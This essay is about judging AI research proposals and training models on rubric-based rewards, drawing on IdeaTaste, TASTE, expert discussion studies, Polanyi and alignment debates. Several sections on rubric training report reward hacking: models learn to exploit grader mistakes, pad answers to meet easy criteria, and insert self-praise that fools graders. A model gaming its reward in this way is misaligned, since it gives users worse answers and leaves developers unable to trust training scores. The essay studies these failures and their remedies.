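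One of the two comparison methods, citation matching, divides the number of sources that a proposal and a paper share by the number of distinct sources they cite between them. If a proposal cites 20 sources, a paper cites 30 and they share 10, the result is 10/40, or 0.25. The score averages the closest match for each proposal and each paper.

Idea matching uses a language model to summarise each document in five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge then checks whether a paper and the most similar proposals agree on each part. Rarer agreement gets more weight. If half of the human papers match another on a part, that part has a weight of 1, and if only one in 16 do, it has a weight of 4.

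Papers by different people also rarely match closely, so Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline. On average, the models reached about 26% of this baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals raised these figures only slightly.

The models' proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach. For example, some language models are too large to fit in a chip's fast memory, so the computer keeps fetching parts of them from slower storage. One 2026 paper trained the model to reuse parts that were already loaded. An AI proposal for the same problem would leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need next. The AI judge counted these as different approaches, but that doesn't show which one was better.

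In a separate test of quality, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which were which, though the reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of the proposals. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was widest on expected success, where the papers scored 71 and the proposals 50. Part of that gap may come from selection, because researchers often abandon failed ideas instead of turning them into papers.

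Agreement with the community was a poor guide to which model had the better ideas. When the models chose their own topics, Llama 4 Scout's idea-matching scores were about two to five times as high as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. But of the six models, reviewers gave Llama's proposals the lowest average rating, 22, and DeepSeek's the highest, 47. DeepSeek's rating was nearly as high as that of the human papers. One possible explanation is that vague or obvious ideas match more papers.

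Half of the proposals that reviewers saw matched no 2026 paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were mostly weaker directions rather than good ideas the community had overlooked. Reviewers gave them an average of 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for the matched proposals. But the overall ratings were almost equal, at 38 and 39, and each group contained only 48 proposals. Si and colleagues also found that ratings made before a project is carried out are a poor guide to its results. Even if the unmatched proposals were weaker on average, one of the 48 could still be excellent, and one might be enough to matter.

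### Being wrong together

Whether agreement is good evidence of accuracy depends on where the errors come from. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and two judges each pick it with probability a. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If experts' errors are independent, each expert is right more often than they agree. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement of 77% would imply an accuracy of about 87%.

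Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a field's common view is right about 80 of 100 pairs and wrong about the other 20, and the experts all follow it, so they agree on all 100. A judge who understands every pair correctly scores 80% against their labels, while a judge who copies the common view scores 100%. The agreement rate can't show whether the experts are right or share an error. Physicists needed new experiments and a new theory to find out that their shared belief in the aether was wrong.

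Experts who trained together are more likely to share errors. TASTE's ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Baig and colleagues asked them to judge as mentors on Anthropic's fellowship would, and defined the top score as an idea worthy of such a mentor. They also selected proposals that resembled mentors' own, which they thought improved quality but reduced novelty, so the researchers were less likely to see original proposals.

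The researchers didn't seem to dislike novelty in the proposals they saw. Baig and colleagues had five AI models judge which proposal in each pair was more novel, and these judgments correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. However, a proposal can be new to the field without challenging the field's beliefs.

LMCA gives an unpopular view a better chance than a simple vote would. Under its instructions, an objection that merely reports what most philosophers think gets no credit for strength, so raters have to consider the argument itself. An original thinker with a clear argument could score well, but if the argument starts from an assumption that all the raters find implausible, they may still agree that it fails.

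IdeaTaste's matching scores are the most susceptible to fashion, because a proposal scores well only if other people soon have the same idea. A correct idea that the field takes ten years to accept would count as a miss.

### Agreement after argument

Defenders of expert agreement can reply that it is stronger evidence after experts have argued than before. Experts who still hold a view after hearing the best objections to it have at least removed some careless mistakes. If another group independently reaches the same view after its own discussion, the agreement is less likely to be due to luck or politeness.

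TASTE can be used to test this because its researchers gave verdicts both before and after talking. Baig and colleagues also compared them with people from a different conversation. The last row of the table uses proposals written for different questions, and the other rows use proposals for the same question.

| Preferences | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
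| All | 53% | 49% |
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 59% | 79% |

Discussion didn't make the researchers agree more overall. The rise from 53% to 68% comes from comparing all preferences before discussion with only the strong-confidence ones afterward. Among strong-confidence preferences at both stages, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, which could easily be chance with only about 70 preferences at each stage.

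The increase from 59% to 79% is more convincing because it is based on 270 comparisons before the discussions and 135 after them, though the same few people and proposals appear repeatedly. It suggests that talking helped the researchers recognise which of their judgments to trust. Before the discussions, an outsider could infer very little from a researcher's strong confidence about whether others would agree, but afterwards they could infer a good deal, at least when the scores were far apart.

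Averaging opinions didn't have the same effect as discussing them. When Baig and colleagues averaged each strong-confidence researcher's original scores with their partner's, agreement with the other pair was 57%. Unless the difference is due to chance, the researchers must have learned something in the discussions that their original scores didn't reflect.

Cooper and colleagues tried a longer discussion, in which four to six people independently rated up to 52 objections, discussed them for seven to eight hours, and revised their ratings only when an argument persuaded them. Each person's initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final ratings differed from it by 0.06 to 0.07. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one objection even though they still held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. They converged much more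 than the two sides did in eight weeks of discussing AI risk, perhaps because single objections are easier to agree on than a forecast for 2100.

Some of this improvement came before the discussion, when Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings with AI judges' ratings available for comparison. This reduced her distance from the group's eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. A funder without time for long meetings could get part of the benefit by asking reviewers to read everything twice.

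Three large disagreements remained after the seven to eight hours. In one, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about whether a position's author had already allowed for the objection. The third was about freedom. Someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth face the same limits, and the raters differed on how strongly this suggests that the two people are equally unfree.

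Unlike TASTE, this exercise had no comparison group, so some of the convergence could come from the raters influencing one another. A second group would still not detect a mistake that everyone in the field makes, because nobody in either discussion would raise it. None of the three projects compared its experts' verdicts with the results of carrying out the work. The 43 projects that Si and colleagues had people complete would allow this test. New reviewers could score the original proposals, discuss them in pairs and revise their scores. Researchers could then check whether the revised scores predicted the results better than the first ones.

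## Checklists of criteria used to train models

Training a model to write research plans requires judgments on many thousands of plans, while experts can discuss only a handful in an afternoon. A developer can instead have another model grade each plan against a rubric, a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. The share of criteria that the plan meets is then the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Criteria from published papers

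Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took both the research goals and the criteria from published papers:

1. A language model read a paper and picked out up to three new insights.
2. For each insight, it described the problem the researchers faced before they had it, including any constraints. This description became the research goal.
3. With the whole paper in view, it listed 15 features that any valid plan should have and summarised the paper's own solution.
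4. A second model cut the list to ten criteria and kept the best goal from each paper.

This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, plus more sets from medicine and other sciences. One goal is to find a way to improve the instructions that language models are given before using software tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The rest cover points missing from the goal, such as how to decide when to stop revising. Experts later rated 84% of such criteria as necessary for a good plan, so a typical list of ten includes one or two unnecessary ones.

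The model being trained, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, receives only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of the same model from before training, but it also receives the criteria and the paper's solution, which should make grading easier than planning. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each criterion, it checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether that part is specific, well justified and no more complicated than necessary. A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation.

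reward = criteria met / all criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets seven of its ten criteria therefore scores 0.7 at 700 words and −0.3 at 800. The model writes eight plans for each goal, and training makes the higher-scoring plans more likely.

### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each expert had 45 minutes per pair, for a total of 225 hours.

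| Question | Judgments favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall preference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% figure reflects predictions, and Si and colleagues found that predictions of this kind were a poor guide to results.

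The low figure for feasibility is surprising because one of the seven guidelines told the grader to check for needless complexity. But the grader couldn't recognise this fault. During training, it judged that the plans were improving on this guideline, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, applied the same guideline and found that they were getting worse.

### A dull plan that wins

Goel and colleagues give every criterion the same weight. A more general method, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Rubrics as Rewards*, allows the weights to differ:

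reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. A language model writes the criteria for each question and labels each one as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3), or a pitfall that the answer should avoid (0.9).

Suppose the foundation wants a plan to test whether giving villages arsenic sensors stops people from drinking from unsafe wells. It grades two plans on five criteria.

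| Criterion | Weight | Dull plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares villages that get sensors with similar ones that don't | 1.0 | no | yes |
| States how many households will take part | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Names a statistical test | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Explains how the team will store its data | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Includes a timetable | 0.3 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 | 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 |

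The dull plan surveys households before and after the sensors arrive, so it can't separate the effect of the sensors from that of a drought or a government campaign. The better plan assigns sensors to villages by lottery and tests the water in each family's kitchen instead of asking which well they use. The kitchen test may be the cleverest idea in either plan, but it gets no points because no criterion covers it.

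The foundation could make the better plan outscore the dull one by raising the first criterion's weight above 1.3. But each additional easy criterion that only the dull plan meets would increase the weight needed.

### From reading a score to training on it

A director who only reads these scores can still learn something from the easy criteria. Researchers who have never seen the checklist usually name a statistical test because they have thought about their analysis, so naming one is a sign of care. But a model in training can learn to name a test in every plan without getting better at analysis, and then meeting the criterion is no longer evidence of a good plan. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target.

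Training also favours criteria that are easy to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study mainly of medical advice, points out that meeting a criterion adds a fixed amount to a weighted sum, however hard the criterion is to meet. Suppose 20% of a model's plans name a test and 20% include a valid comparison. Naming a test takes one sentence, so training might soon raise that share to 100%, which would increase the average reward by 0.7 × 0.8 / 3.0, or 0.19. If the same amount of training would raise the share with a valid comparison only to 50%, the average reward would increase by 1.0 × 0.3 / 3.0, or 0.10.

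The study also measured this incentive directly by editing 300 medical answers from an untrained model. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Training can also teach a model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4o-mini to grade medical answers and checked its verdicts with three stronger models. On answers from an untrained model, 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave credit that most of the stronger models denied. They then trained a model against GPT-4o-mini's grades and checked the criteria it newly earned credit for at each stage. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training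 and 65% by the end. The 10% is a share of all verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures, but the rise during training shows that the model increasingly gained reward from grading errors.

Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were of three kinds, in roughly equal shares. It gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or mentioned the right topic without making the right point. A stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made these errors about a seventh as often. With this grader, the stronger models rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine, and the share didn't grow.

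### Measuring the gap

A perfect grader would still miss whatever the criteria leave out. After training a model with the stronger grader, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judge models compare its medical answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

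In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the gap during training by having a second, stronger model grade the answers every 20 steps. The table shows their result alongside the others.

| Experiment | Score of the kind that training rewarded | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, research plans | Kept rising | Stronger grader's score diverged after about step 120 |
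| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions | Judges without it preferred the original on 78.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | Rose to 72% | Peaked at 31% near step 240, then fell to about 28% |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, medicine | Rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | Fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |

The separate check in the last row uses criteria doctors wrote to judge whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. In one case, the user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

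Language models did the grading in all these checks, so part of the gap could reflect their biases. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that was always too harsh would lower every score equally, so it couldn't make one curve bend down while the other rose. But a judge that scored long answers lower could produce that bend, because the answers grew longer during training. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the whole gap.

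The same pattern had appeared with another kind of reward, a model of human preferences. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2023 work by Leo Gao and colleagues showing that training too long against such a model lowers the score from a better judge.

Training on rubrics can improve answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same method improved creative and practical writing, and two judge models that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts also preferred the trained model's plans, though the researchers had stopped training at step 100, before the two graders diverged.

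### Criteria specific to each question

A model can easily satisfy a fixed list of virtues, such as "well organised", in the same way every time. Goel and colleagues trained a smaller version of Qwen3 with rewards based on the specific criteria, the general guidelines, or both. Claude Sonnet 4 judged what percentage of the criteria the new plans met. The untrained model met 12.0%, compared with 19.8% after training on specific criteria, 20.9% on guidelines and 29.7% on both. The test used both kinds of check, which favours the model trained on both.

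Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that question-specific criteria worked better than a fixed list, but much of the criteria's value came from the reference answers used to write them. The table shows scores on 1,000 medical conversations for small models trained with different rewards. In every case, the grader gave each answer a single overall rating.

| What the grader saw besides the question and answer | Score |
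|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best criteria added 12 points over a grader given neither criteria nor a reference answer, and about four points over one given the reference answer. Unsolved research problems have no reference answer to give the grader.

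Even specific criteria can also be easy to infer from the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, had a model check for criteria that could be inferred from the question alone, and it flagged 31% of those in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set. A plan that restates the goal may earn credit for these, although meeting stated requirements is also part of planning well. PaperGym takes each question from a paper's aims and background and bases the criteria on its methods and experiments, which cuts the share to 3.7%. When a judge model ranked plans from three versions of a small model, it preferred the version trained on PaperGym 58% of the time, a version trained on an existing set of science rubrics 28%, and the untrained version 14%.

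### Updating the criteria and adding penalties

Most methods fix the criteria before training begins, when nobody knows which shortcuts the model will find. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answers containing self-praise, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fools the grader. The paper's method repeatedly compares answers from the model in training with those from an earlier version. Another model looks for differences that the existing criteria don't cover and turns them into new criteria.

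They tested it on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. AlpacaEval also has a version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed criteria that people wrote | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, with new criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

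With fixed criteria, the whole improvement disappears after the correction. Updating the criteria leaves a gain of about two points.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing criteria to train an agent that writes cited research reports. If the agent starts copying its sources word for word to improve its citation score, the system can add a criterion that penalises copying. To limit the amount of grading, the system keeps the added criteria that best separate the agent's current answers and drops those on which all the answers score the same. This removes requirements that the agent has mastered, but it can also remove an important one that every answer still fails. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, though that gain reflects the whole training stage, not just the changing criteria.

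Penalties seem to work better when they target faults someone has already seen. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria, perhaps because it is hard to predict a model's mistakes before training. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that responds to evidence of cheating by rewriting the wording that the model exploited and adding a penalty, which grows if the fault returns. This still depends on detecting the fault. Penalising a symptom may also leave the underlying problem in place. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a tighter length limit made the medical answers 42% shorter but raised their score on the doctors' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1.

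### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes another remedy, which is to sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This stops easy criteria from making up for a missing essential one. In the arsenic example, the first two criteria could form a group about the study's design and the other three a group about running it. The better plan completes the first group and still earns 1.7/3.0, or 0.57, while the dull plan completes only the second and drops to 1.3/3.0, or 0.43.

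On the doctors' criteria, grouping raised the trained model's score from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single requirement, with a condition that cancels its credit, raised the score to 36.8. Using a grader that read the original list and gave one overall score produced about the same result, 36.7. All three are far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because an answer can still gain by adding material that completes another group. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a model neglects aspects of quality that few criteria cover. Its method compares answers on each aspect separately, so an aspect with many criteria doesn't dominate the reward.

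Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut raises the reward every time. Late in training on science questions, the stronger grader gave an average score of 57.4% to the model trained with half the criteria left out and 50.4% to the model trained on all of them. But the second model had scored 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have helped more than leaving criteria out. A developer can only know when to stop by checking the answers with something other than the training reward.

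### Review by people outside the training

Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for this purpose during development and saved the human experts for a single comparison at the end. This kept the experts' verdict independent. If the researchers had consulted the same experts after every change and kept whatever the experts liked, they would have been tuning the method to win the experts' approval. The final comparison also produced the clearest evidence that the plans had become needlessly complicated.

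The developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as an outside grader, and Goel and colleagues say these developers would need human experts throughout. When three leading models judged the same plans as the experts, under the same instructions, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough agreement to show which of two models is better on average over many plans, but relying on the models' verdicts could easily mislead a funder choosing between two particular plans.

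Carrying out both plans for all 100 goals would test them more directly than expert review does. If each plan took 103 hours, the average in Si and colleagues' experiment, this would take 20,600 hours, about 90 times as long as the review.

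## What research taste and strategic judgment contain besides predictions

A grader can check a criterion only if someone has put it into words, and experts often can't say what they are looking for. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought this was true of skilled work in general, including science. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argues that no rules can explain how a scientist finds a good idea to start from, and no firm rules exist for confirming or rejecting the result. If he is right, even a very long checklist will leave out part of a good judgment.

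### Knowing more than one can say

Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A correct rule may not help someone who lacks it. A cyclist who starts to fall has to steer towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean, but a beginner who memorises this rule will still fall off.

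Polanyi's explanation is that skilled people rely on many clues without attending to them, which is why a pianist who concentrates on their fingers can become unable to play. His clearest evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary published in 1949. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they couldn't say which syllables led to shocks. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 and confirmed it in 1960. Polanyi (1964) values the experiment in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing* because it lets an observer see that someone else knows something they can't put into words.

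The experimenters detected this hidden knowledge by checking predictions, so forecasts can capture some expertise that a checklist can't. The adviser who gives the arsenic sensor a 70% chance of passing its trial may not know where the number comes from, but a long record of good forecasts would still show that the adviser knows something. However, a scorer can only use questions someone has thought to ask, and Polanyi believed that finding a good question takes tacit knowledge too.

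In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* that *more Meno* quotes, Polanyi says that to see a problem is to see something hidden. He connects this to a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't, you can't expect to find it. He answers that researchers have a tacit sense of a solution before they reach it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* replies that the puzzle can be solved without tacit knowledge. One simple answer is that people can know a description without knowing what fits it, as when detectives look for the owner of a fingerprint. This explains how someone can search once they have a question, but not why some researchers ask better questions than others.

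Experts also use tacit judgment to decide what to ignore. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving up surprisingly large energies when they struck a metal wire. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, says that this finding, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought them worth repeating, and they appear to have missed nothing by ignoring them. A reviewer who checked Rayleigh's report claim by claim might have accepted it. But one correct dismissal is weak evidence of how often such instincts are right, and Polanyi accepts that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work of great merit.

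### Ideas that deserve work but not belief

A scientist who knew exactly how likely every idea was to be true would still have to decide which ones to work on. In a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of science, Nyrup distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means being willing to rely on it in further reasoning or in practice, while pursuing it means spending time and money to test and develop it, usually to find out whether to accept it.

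Many earlier philosophers treated reasons for pursuing an idea as weak reasons for accepting it. Wesley Salmon, for example, equated an idea's plausibility before testing with its probability. Larry Laudan and Martin Curd both challenged this assumption in 1980.

Laudan had already suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than all its rivals (von Eckardt, 1990, *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*). According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, he judges theories by the number and importance of the problems they solve. The rule turns a judgment about a tradition's promise into a tally of its results. But someone still has to decide how important each problem is, and a new approach has few results to count. Von Eckardt criticises the rule with special attention to cognitive science, at a time when people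 disputed whether that field was worth pursuing.

Nyrup instead builds on the American philosopher C. S. Peirce's "economy of research", in which scientists choose the work they expect to learn the most from, given their limited resources. This can mean pursuing an idea that is probably false. Suppose a laboratory is considering two ways to filter arsenic out of water and, for simplicity, puts a dollar value on each.

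| | Coating that makes filters last longer | Filter made from brick waste |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 80% | 5% |
| Value if it works | $500,000 | $15 million |
| Cost of a full trial | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Expected gain from a full trial | $200,000 | −$250,000 |

The coating looks like the better project. Then a researcher thinks of a $20,000 bench test for the brick waste. The material is certain to pass if it works and has a 10% chance of passing if it doesn't. The laboratory pays for the full trial only if the material passes, which has a 14.5% chance of happening (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10). The expected cost falls to $20,000 + 0.145 × $1 million, or $165,000. The expected value is still 0.05 × $15 million, or $750,000, so the expected gain becomes $585,000.

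The brick waste is now a much better project than the alternative, though it is no more likely to work than before. A forecaster who correctly gave it a 5% chance of working would have contributed one number to this decision. The researcher who thought of the bench test changed the decision, but would get no credit if we scored only forecasts about whether brick waste works.

In basic research, the value of a success is harder to express in dollars. Polanyi judges scientific merit by three criteria: plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider field and the interest of the subject. He thinks physics makes up for its dull subject matter with accuracy and wide scope, while biology makes up for its lower accuracy with the interest of living things. The criteria conflict because plausibility and scientific value favour work that fits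 current beliefs, while originality favours work that surprises people.

Polanyi adds that a problem should be neither too hard nor too easy for the person who takes it on. Two scientists can therefore be right to choose different problems, even if they agree about the merits of both. A benchmark question about which of two proposals is better can't test this part of the choice unless it specifies who would do the work.

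### How researchers train their taste

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes research taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah's exercises provide much more feedback, though of lower quality. In one, a researcher lists some ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings they disagree about. In another, the researcher notices when somebody else tries an idea they once had, and compares the result with what they expected. People who brainstorm seriously have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try, so they can check many of their judgments against other people's results.

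Some researchers use "taste" more broadly, for the judgment behind any research decision without an obvious answer, such as whether to explore a strange result. People can develop this judgment faster for smaller decisions, because a poor experimental design may become obvious within hours, while a bad choice of problem can take years to show. Common advice is to write down a prediction before running an experiment, reading a paper's results or asking a mentor's opinion, and then to work out the reason for any surprise. *Two rules for good research taste* gives a first-person account of learning a theory without testing it in this way, in which the writer spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning before understanding why it would never work.

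A student who gets good at predicting a mentor's opinions has also learned the mentor's mistakes, unlike one who gets good at predicting experimental results. Olah includes a dissent from the researcher Christian Szegedy, who says most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and most of his best work started as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored good advice and failed.

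Other parts of the advice involve no scorable prediction. Olah asks researchers what their taste is ultimately for and whether the problems they choose serve that goal. The goal might be understanding something, enjoying the work or improving the world. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests looking for a problem that isolates the main obstacle in a field, even if solving it wouldn't sound impressive. A model trained to predict citations or awards might well undervalue such a project.

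### Research that only thinking can check

Carlsmith attributes the natural sciences' good record of evaluating research mainly to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Evaluation seems harder in fields where these are less available. Economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists find it harder to settle debates about ideas that make no testable predictions.

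Carlsmith calls work conceptual research when experiments and formal methods give little help in evaluating it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He also includes parts of AI alignment, such as clarifying what could go wrong or choosing an overall strategy. People judge this work by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't get to see the answer afterwards. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

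Carlsmith's main reason for thinking conceptual research is harder to evaluate than empirical science is that people disagree about it more widely and persistently. Human judgment still provides some evidence, and he thinks philosophy and ethics have made progress. But a developer who trains a model on human verdicts needs most of them to be right, and lasting disagreement means many are wrong.

Carlsmith doesn't conclude that conceptual research will be harder to automate. In April 2025 he already considered leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and philosophy doesn't require waiting for laboratory results. Some conceptual questions can also later be tested by experiment. For example, researchers discussed how AI systems might deceive their developers long before they had systems capable enough to experiment on. He therefore hopes to automate empirical alignment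 research first, and then use it to test and improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

The distinction between the two kinds of research is less clear in practice, because ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. Suppose the arsenic sensor and a laboratory keep giving different readings for the same wells. Repeating both tests only confirms the difference. Somebody has to suspect that the two tests measure different things, perhaps because the laboratory counts arsenic stuck to sediment while the sensor detects only dissolved arsenic. The team can then check this idea by filtering the water and testing it again.

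A developer could train an AI system to make suggestions like this by rewarding the ones that experiments confirm. It is much harder to reward the system for correctly reporting that a study has no hidden mistake. A reviewer can check a flaw that the system points out, but has no particular experiment to run when the system reports none.

Much of strategic judgment has the same difficulty. The foundation's director can check each reason the adviser gives for funding the sensor, but can't check the adviser's assurance that no important consideration is missing.

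### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers can train AI systems on huge numbers of tasks with checkable answers, such as those in programming and mathematics. If this training also makes the systems good at choosing problems and weighing strategies, nobody needs a way to check every part of those judgments.

Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve models on other tasks, including ones where human judgment is unreliable.

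Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a different hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although much of its research on supervising AI focused on them. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels don't benefit from reasoning. But Leike thinks that models can automate alignment research anyway, for several reasons:

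- Researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas. For example, one AI system can try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the transcript.
- Developers could train models directly on examples of good research taste.
- Models could try many ideas, including ones that a person with better taste would reject. They could then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones many times.
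- People could keep making the decisions that require taste, which take up only a very small fraction of the time his team spends on research.

Except for the training examples, these are mostly ways of managing without taste. They should help, but choosing the most interesting findings requires taste too. Suppose models carry out 1,000 projects and ten produce something important. A filter that keeps 90% of the important findings and 10% of the rest will pass nine important findings and 99 others. People then have 108 findings to read instead of 1,000, but only about 8% of them are important. Replication will remove results that were due to chance, but it won't remove trivial results that replicate.

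How long a decision takes is also a poor measure of how much it matters. A team might spend two weeks choosing a project and most of a year carrying it out, and a bad choice wastes the year. If these decisions take 5% of a team's time and AI does everything else instantly, the team can work at most 20 times as fast, with all of its time then spent choosing what to do next.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skills learned on checkable tasks will transfer to tasks that people judge badly. Models already write well, but they argue that training on human feedback explains this better than transfer does, because people can usually recognise good writing. Human feedback can't produce the same success on tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed.

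Developers could train a model on an easier task that resembles the hard one, but they would need to know that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out. Developers could understand how models generalise well enough to predict whether the skill will carry over, or they could get better at evaluating the hard task itself. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried that the skill will fade after deployment, because developers can keep training the model on data from real use.

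A commenter on Leike's essay questions whether anyone can separate the fuzzy parts of research from the rest. The commenter is optimistic that AI will speed up alignment research, but points out that a model writing ordinary research code makes dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as how to organise the code, which results to plot and which patterns to bring to someone's attention. It isn't practical for people to check every decision, and closely related models may make the same subtle mistakes, so having one model check another won't reliably catch them.

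The reply also argues that good judgment may become less likely to transfer as models improve. Mathematicians explain their proofs to one another in writing, so a model that learns to prove theorems can also learn from them how to explain a proof clearly. Once models do work that people can't, there will be fewer human examples to learn from, and developers will rely more on people's preferences between outputs.

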